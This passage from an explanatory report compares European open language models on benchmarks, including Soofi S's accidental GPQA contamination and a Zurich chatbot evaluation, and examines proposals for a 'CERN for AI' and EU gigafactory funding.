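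Outside translation, EuroLLM-22B is well behind the best open models of similar size. On MMLU-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 76.7% and Mistral's 24B model scored 67.4%. Both are only open-weight, and their training data is secret. But OLMo 3.1 32B, a fully open American model, scored 66.5%, so full openness alone can't explain the European models' weakness in English.

### Soofi S and the leaked exam questions

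Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S against 15 other base models and found that it beat every earlier European "sovereign" model in the comparison on average. These are some of their results:

| Base model | English average | German average | HumanEval (code) | LBPP (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 77.3 | 85.3 | 73.8 | 31.0 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 71.1 | 79.4 | 30.2 | 6.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 68.9 | 76.7 | 39.3 | 10.7 |
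| Olmo 3 32B | 75.8 | 74.7 | 63.0 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 81.3 | 87.6 | 67.1 | 32.4 |

Again the developers ran the tests themselves, and they used a version of Apertus that the Swiss team has since replaced. More seriously, the developers' training data included reworded practice questions, which they had meant to take only from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. After the release, outsiders who inspected the published data found reworded questions from the actual GPQA exam, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA has no training portion, but its files are labelled "train" by default, and the developers' software selected data by label. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) dates the corrected report to 24 July 2026.

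The team withdrew its GPQA scores and recalculated the averages without them. It also found that three benchmarks it had not used in its evaluation had leaked in the same way. The team tracked the GPQA score during training but noticed nothing odd, because it rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, much like the other scores. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was public, so a similar leak in a model with secret data could easily go unnoticed.

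Even apart from the leak, Soofi S was trained on questions in the style of many standard tests, which probably raised its scores. Its results on LBPP, a coding test designed to guard against this kind of contamination, give a rough idea of how much. Soofi S beats Olmo 3 by almost 11 points on HumanEval but loses to it by about one point on LBPP. It still leads the European models on LBPP, with 31.0% against 10.7% for EuroLLM-22B and 6.4% for Apertus. The claim that it beats earlier European models therefore looks sound, at least for code, but its lead over Olmo 3 in English is less certain.

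The most informative comparison is with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, because the Soofi team copied its design without changes. Any difference in performance should therefore come mainly from the training data and recipe. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher on average in German and 0.6 points higher in English, although it did slightly worse on competition mathematics in German. So a model can improve considerably in German without getting worse in English.

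Soofi S is also efficient to run. With long documents and 32 simultaneous requests, it produced about 4,800 tokens per second on one chip, nine times as many as Mistral's 14B model. Apertus 70B did not fit on a single chip in that set-up.

These tests also compare Apertus and EuroLLM independently, since the Soofi team built neither. Apertus's base model scored slightly higher in both English and German, which agrees with the EuroLLM team's own finding. But the tests may exaggerate the gap in English. EuroLLM scored only 25.1% on GSM8K in English but 62.6% on a German version of a similar test, and it seems unlikely to be that much better at math in German.

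### Swiss knowledge, Romansh and the newest models

The Apertus team wrote a test of regional knowledge, SwitzerlandQA, in English and Switzerland's four national languages. Apertus 70B scored 67.2%, the best result of any fully open model, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.3% and Gemma 3 27B scored 71.0%. Covering more languages doesn't seem to make up for weaker general knowledge, even on questions about Switzerland.

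Romansh translation is a clearer success. The Swiss team used BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, from 0 to 100. From Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form, into German, Apertus 70B scored 44.7 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 35.6. For Sutsilvan, a small regional variety, the scores were 27.9 and 16.0. Both models are much worse at writing Romansh. From German into Sutsilvan, Apertus scored 8.2 and Llama 6.6. The benchmark was a preliminary version and Llama 3.3 is now old, so these results don't show that Apertus leads today.

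Teuken has fallen behind. In the Swiss team's tests, Teuken-7B scored 49.0% on MMLU and 38.1% on GSM8K, while Apertus 8B scored 60.9% and 62.9%. Aleph Alpha's Pharia dates from the same period. Aleph Alpha said at the time that its own model performed about as well as the latest open models of 7B to 8B parameters, but those models are now long out of date.

There is little evidence of how well the newest models perform. No benchmark scores have been found that would allow a fair comparison of Kolibri-1 with the others. LeMagIT judges that it is not the strongest open-weight reasoning model, which is consistent with its modest training run. Le Fil IA reports that Kolibri splits German text into 11% fewer tokens than GPT-5 does, so it has less to process for the same document. When the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5, it claimed performance comparable to other models of similar size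 but left the scores for a later technical report.

EU MMLU, an independent test that the European Commission's translation department published in 2026, could be used to compare all of these models. It has more than 1,000 multiple-choice questions and so far covers 16 official EU languages. According to Slator (2026), professional translators and translation students translated the questions from scratch, whereas many other multilingual tests start from AI output. No EU MMLU results for Apertus, EuroLLM, Soofi S or Kolibri have turned up.

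### Who uses the models, and what they find

Most of the evidence on use concerns Apertus, which had four million downloads across all versions in a year and has at least 70 known deployments. An early count on the download page for the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 showed only 2,443 downloads in a month, though people can also use the model through hosting services without downloading it.

Ticino is the clearest example of a good fit for Apertus. The canton's migration office handles personal documents in several languages, so it needs accurate translation and strong data protection. Binaghi told Swissinfo that Artificialy often prefers the model for sensitive documents and for translation between Switzerland's national languages, adding, "We're not doing charity." But he said Apertus still trails other open-weight models at agentic work, in which a model carries out several steps by itself,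 such as comparing and booking flights.

The most detailed outside test comes from Liip, a Zurich digital agency. Its chatbot, ZüriCityGPT, finds relevant pages on the city's website and uses a language model to answer from them. One version uses Apertus and another an OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports automatic scores for several hundred answers to real users. The scoring system rated 59% of Apertus 1.5's answers as good, up from 40% for version 1.0. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family, reached 87%.

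The larger problem was faithfulness, or how far an answer sticks to the sources. Apertus 1.5 scored 0.56, barely above version 1.0's 0.53, while Luna scored 0.84. Some of the gap comes from Liip's setup. Liip gave the Apertus version half as much source text per question because Apertus cost about four times as much per token. It also used a different search model to find the pages. When someone asked how old Zurich is, Apertus scored 6 out of 6 in German and 2 in English, most likely because the search model was poor at matching an English question to German pages. Liip thinks the gap depends as much on the search system as on Apertus itself.

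Version 1.5 also refuses more often. When asked who the mayor was, version 1.0 gave an outdated name, while version 1.5 replied that its sources did not contain the answer. Liip's scoring penalised the refusal more heavily than the wrong name, but a city that runs a public information service might well prefer the refusal. On 20 identical questions, Luna won six, Apertus won two and 12 were ties. Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used Apertus in client projects because it felt the model wasn't ready.

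Lavrovsky tells disappointed users that Apertus is a foundation for companies, institutions and researchers to adapt, and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. The models that others have derived from Apertus support this answer, and it is fair to someone who expected a free Swiss ChatGPT, but it is less convincing for Liip, which did what the developers recommend and built a product on Apertus. A company that only needs a model to adapt can also choose Qwen, Gemma or Mistral, which score higher on most tests. Apertus therefore appeals mainly to users who need to know what is in the training data or who work in languages that other developers neglect.

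There is no comparable evidence for the other projects. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe* describes Soofi S as intended for organisations that want to run AI on their own infrastructure, for example to analyse long technical documents. Kolibri came out only in October 2026, and Prelude in December. EuroLLM has been available for longer, but there are no known reports of deployments on the scale of those for Apertus. The European Commission's document summarisation service, eSummary, runs on the translation department's Mixtral-based model, although EuroLLM would have been an obvious choice.

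## Would a "CERN for AI" serve Europe better than separate projects?

Europe's public projects train fairly small models on small, separate budgets, so combining them seems natural. Since 2018, researchers and politicians have proposed a "CERN for AI", a large, jointly funded institution named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They mean quite different things by the term, and the EU has used it for something that barely resembles CERN.

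### What CERN is and what the proposals borrow

Twelve countries, including Switzerland and the UK, founded CERN by treaty in 1954. Member states fund it roughly in proportion to national income and share equipment, most notably the Large Hadron Collider, that Chatham House describes as prohibitively expensive. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Scientists from all over Europe come for a time and then take what they learned back to their universities and companies.

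The idea of a "CERN for AI" began with CLAIRE, a network of research laboratories that the computer scientist Holger Hoos and colleagues started in 2018. CLAIRE's *FAQ* describes research centres across Europe with a new central facility as their hub. Its *CERN for AI* adds that the public should own and operate the infrastructure.

The leaders of CAIRNE, formerly CLAIRE, want to copy CERN closely. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens call for a pan-European research centre modelled on CERN, with a treaty, purely public funding and long-term budgets. Each country would send one scientific and one political delegate to the governing body. They want "like-minded countries" to join EU members, which leaves room for Switzerland and the UK. They name no budget and do not discuss whether the centre would release its models.

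The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, argue that earlier proposals focused too narrowly on AI for science and academia. CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists one of these, a "CERN for AI in Science" that the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed in March 2024. CFG wants an institution that could one day advance the world's most capable AI systems, and estimates that it would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

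*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes an institution to pioneer "trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside teams, as at the American defence research agency DARPA, while in-house teams would do sensitive work in a secure central facility. Political representatives of the member countries would decide strategy, with advice from two independent expert boards. The centre wants the UK, Switzerland and Canada as founding members alongside EU and EEA countries.

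CFG proposes that the institution release its models openly at first. If a model became too dangerous for that, the institution would license its weights to vetted companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models private and offer those models only through its own service. CFG does not promise to publish training data, so even the early models might be only open-weight.

| | CERN | CAIRNE's proposal | CFG's blueprint | EU gigafactories |
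|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaty | Treaty | EU joint undertaking | Contracts to buy computing time |
| Money | Member states | Public only | EU, states and companies | Mostly private |
| Control | Member states | Member states | Member states | Industry-led consortia |
| Location | One main site | One centre | Central hub and outside partners | Up to seven facilities |
| Results | Generally available | Not specified | Open at first, restricted if dangerous | Up to each customer |

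A rival proposal is modelled on Airbus. European governments helped pay for the first Airbus aircraft, but Airbus still had to sell them to airlines. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Public AI, which hosts Apertus, has the report on its website. The economist Diane Coyle, a co-author of the report, argues in Social Europe's *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure* for a publicly funded, commercially operated alternative to American platforms. The Concorde Foundation, a French think tank, also proposed an AI Airbus in February 2025. Szczepanski (2025) criticised that proposal as unimaginative in *The Concorde Foundation proposes an AI Airbus*.

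An AI company modelled on Airbus would have to find paying customers, which would push it to build models people want to use. Some of Europe's public models have almost no users outside research. But Airbus took about three decades to deliver more aircraft than Boeing, and aircraft designs sell for much longer than AI models.

### What the EU has done

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took up the idea in July 2024, when she proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (The Next Web, 2024). By February 2025 she was using the comparison for a public-private partnership to build AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres. She called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025).

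Hoos and Irgens reject the comparison between gigafactories and CERN, and they are right that the two are not much alike. A gigafactory would give researchers and companies access to chips, as CERN gives physicists access to its equipment. But it would have no common research programme, and private consortia would run it.

The gigafactories are also far from built. The EU already has 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, and it opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 (Open Future, *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories*, 2026). Of the announced €30 billion investment, about €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026).

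Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the EU's maximum contribution to each project:

- **Smaller sites (up to four):** €100 million in the first phase and €400 million in the second.
- **Larger sites (up to three):** €200 million in the first phase and €800 million in the second.

That adds up to €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which member states have yet to adopt. Participating states must at least match the EU's share. The consortium has to finance construction itself, because the public money is a promise by governments to buy computing time once a site is running.

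| Initiative | Announced | Firm EU commitment | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | About €2 billion, half from member states | Close to €1 billion | 19 selected |
| AI gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion | No winners yet |
| RAISE | No total found | No total found | Research grants, no central laboratory |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing for a year | Computing time for one winner | Winner chosen |
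| European Future AI Lab | Over €1 billion | Unconfirmed | Start planned for spring 2027 |

The figure for the AI factories comes from EUbusiness. In April 2026, EuroHPC also offered €25 million to improve coordination between them, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU launches call for proposals to strengthen European AI ecosystem* (2026).

RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is the closest successor to von der Leyen's research council. CFG argues in *Raise the bar* that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. Hoos and Irgens see the Commission's AI-for-science programme as largely a set of calls for research grants. Grants can pay for good research, but they do not create a lasting institution with its own staff and machines.

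The EU is also sponsoring a large open model through its Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which asked developers to propose one with more than 400 billion parameters. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium*, the winner, EUROPA, will make its model openly available. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* names the Italian company Domyn as the consortium's leader and reports that the model will cover all 24 official EU languages.

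The entry rules kept the existing public projects from leading a bid, even though the EU had funded two of them for years. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), a company had to lead the bid, and applicants had to have built models with at least 100 billion parameters. Universities lead Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, and the largest model released by any of the three projects has 70 billion.

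The European Future AI Lab may be closer to the original idea. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up the lab with private partners to work on frontier models. It would start with more than €1 billion, about 27 times OpenEuroLLM's budget but around 3% of what CFG asked for. No member list or model release policy appears to be public, so it is too early to tell how much the lab will resemble CERN.

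### Would pooling bring enough computing power?

Merging the existing projects would not bring Europe close to the leading companies. Pretraining both sizes of Apertus 1.0, EuroLLM-22B, Soofi S and Kolibri-1 took about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total, three quarters of them for Apertus 70B. Meta used more than four times as many for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. A merger would save some duplicated work on data and testing, but the case for a CERN for AI depends mainly on new funding.

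New money could make a large difference. By the Swiss team's estimate, training Apertus 70B takes 8.8 million GPU-hours, which a site with 100,000 chips could complete in less than four days if the work divided perfectly. Even if the European Future AI Lab spent only half of its €1 billion on computing, at an illustrative €2 per GPU-hour, it could buy 250 million GPU-hours, about 28 times the Apertus estimate. It could not use all of this on one model, since developers also need computing power for experiments and failed runs. But it looks like Europe could solve its lack of scale for much less than €30 billion, at least for training a single large model.

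CFG itself points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that made rapid progress with relatively few resources. This suggests that the biggest budget doesn't always win, which is encouraging for a European newcomer but also weakens the case for spending €25 billion on data centres.

### Can a joint institution move fast enough?

Treaties take years to negotiate, and AI changes in months. CFG accepts this objection, so it rejects a treaty. It prefers a joint undertaking because EuroHPC, an EU body of that type, began operating only 10 months after the Commission proposed it.

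EuroHPC's later record is less encouraging. CFG acknowledges that EuroHPC struggled to recruit specialists. Its procurement of AI gigafactories has also moved slowly. Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025, and the call for bids opened almost 18 months later with a deadline of 12 November 2026. In October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the deadline had been moved to 3 December because no bids had arrived. The lack of bids alone means little, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last moment. Nokia, Telia and three other firms were still forming a Nordic-Baltic consortium in mid-November, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

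A second delay, to 4 February 2027, applies only to the smaller sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes this to member states needing time to complete their budget procedures. A CERN for AI that depended on contributions from many governments would face the same problem, whatever its legal form.

Winning consortia have up to 18 months to begin operations, so some gigafactories may not open until the second half of 2028. An EU envoy warned in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) that Europe has until roughly the winter or spring before that to catch up, so those gigafactories would miss the envoy's deadline.

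Hoos and Irgens value a treaty because it makes it harder for governments to change their minds. Recent EU policy gives them some support. In September 2025, von der Leyen called a European AI essential for the continent's independence. A year later, she told the European Parliament that Europe doesn't need to develop the frontier technology itself to gain the most value from it (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*). Such a shift could badly harm a laboratory with a ten-year plan. But stable funding can also prolong a bad plan. CFG puts the average lifespan of an AI chip at four years, so an AI laboratory would have to keep replacing its main equipment, whereas physicists can use an accelerator for decades.

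### Would companies outbid it, and would it crowd out other ideas?

A "CERN for AI" would compete with companies for staff, chips and users, whereas CERN has no commercial competitors. By the time the laboratory had trained a model, a company might have released a better one.

CFG proposes paying competitive salaries and choosing research that neither companies nor universities are likely to do. The choice of research seems the more promising part. Apertus attracted users because its data was documented and it covered neglected languages, and a larger institution could extend that work without having to beat the best commercial model. History also supports Hoos and Irgens in one respect. Europe founded CERN partly because European scientists were leaving for America, and many European AI researchers now work for American companies.

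A single centre could also repeat the same mistake across all its models. The separate projects have tried different approaches. Apertus applied websites' opt-outs retroactively to old crawls, TildeOpen gave smaller languages extra weight, and Soofi concentrated on German. A single management would probably have chosen fewer of these. Separate organisations do not guarantee variety, though, since Soofi copied an Nvidia design and Prelude follows one from Alibaba.

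CFG proposes to preserve variety inside one institution by funding many risky programmes, of which perhaps only one in ten would need to succeed. Its success would depend on how programme directors divide the computing time. If one flagship model took most of it, the other programmes would have little left.

Open Future objects more broadly to large-scale computing, arguing that building huge sites before there is European demand for them steers the EU's AI sector towards methods that need such sites. The tender also lets large foreign cloud companies become major customers, and the services they run there may fall outside the sovereignty rules. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* treats AI as a "normal technology" and argues that public investment should aim at public value. On that view, a good translation system for a cantonal office may be a better use of public money than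 an attempt to match OpenAI.

### Safety research or another competitor?

CFG wants safety to be a central purpose of the institution. At least a quarter of its staff and computing budget would go to basic research, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and ways to guarantee limits on a model's behaviour. A public laboratory could do this work even if it brought in no revenue, and could let outside researchers study large models on terms that companies might refuse.

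But CFG also wants the laboratory to be able to advance the frontier, which could add another competitor to a race that many safety researchers already consider too fast. CFG hopes that a careful public developer would set an example and start a "race to the top". That is possible, but companies could just as easily speed up in response to a well-funded European laboratory. Von der Leyen's policy has the same tension, since in September 2026 she called for Europe to "pace the frontier" while the EU was inviting bids for sites that could train frontier models.

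Safety could also conflict with openness. Under CFG's plan, the institution would stop releasing weights once its models became dangerous enough, which might be about when they became competitive with the best commercial ones. That would be a serious loss for people who chose Apertus because they can inspect and keep it. A laboratory that did only safety research on moderately sized models would avoid much of this conflict, but it would learn less about the most capable systems.

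### What Apertus and OpenEuroLLM can show

Apertus is more centralised than OpenEuroLLM. Its three institutions produced a 70B model with one supercomputer, while OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners, with time on four machines, have got only as far as the 9.1B Prelude. This looks like strong evidence for concentrating resources.

The Swiss AI Initiative started in December 2023 and took about 21 months to release Apertus, while OpenEuroLLM took about 22 months to release Prelude. These similar timelines make the comparison less clear. The projects differ mainly in what they built, and the Swiss team had far more computing power, on a machine that its own partner runs. OpenEuroLLM also spent much of its first year on small research models rather than a large one.

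Other projects suggest that training on a single machine may matter more than having few partners. EuroLLM has members in several countries but trained its 22B model on one supercomputer in Barcelona. The Soofi consortium, also fairly large, rented one commercial system and finished its main training in about three months. If so, Europe could get some of the benefits of a central laboratory by giving an existing consortium a long, uninterrupted allocation on one large machine. But four projects with different budgets, goals and experience aren't enough to establish this pattern.

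The leaders of Apertus, EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM do not appear to have commented publicly on merging their projects. Their known complaints have different remedies. A well-funded central facility could solve Hajič's difficulty in finding computing power for OpenEuroLLM's final models. Participants at the Lausanne summit complained that teams keep failed experiments and training settings to themselves, and they could fix much of that by publishing theirs.
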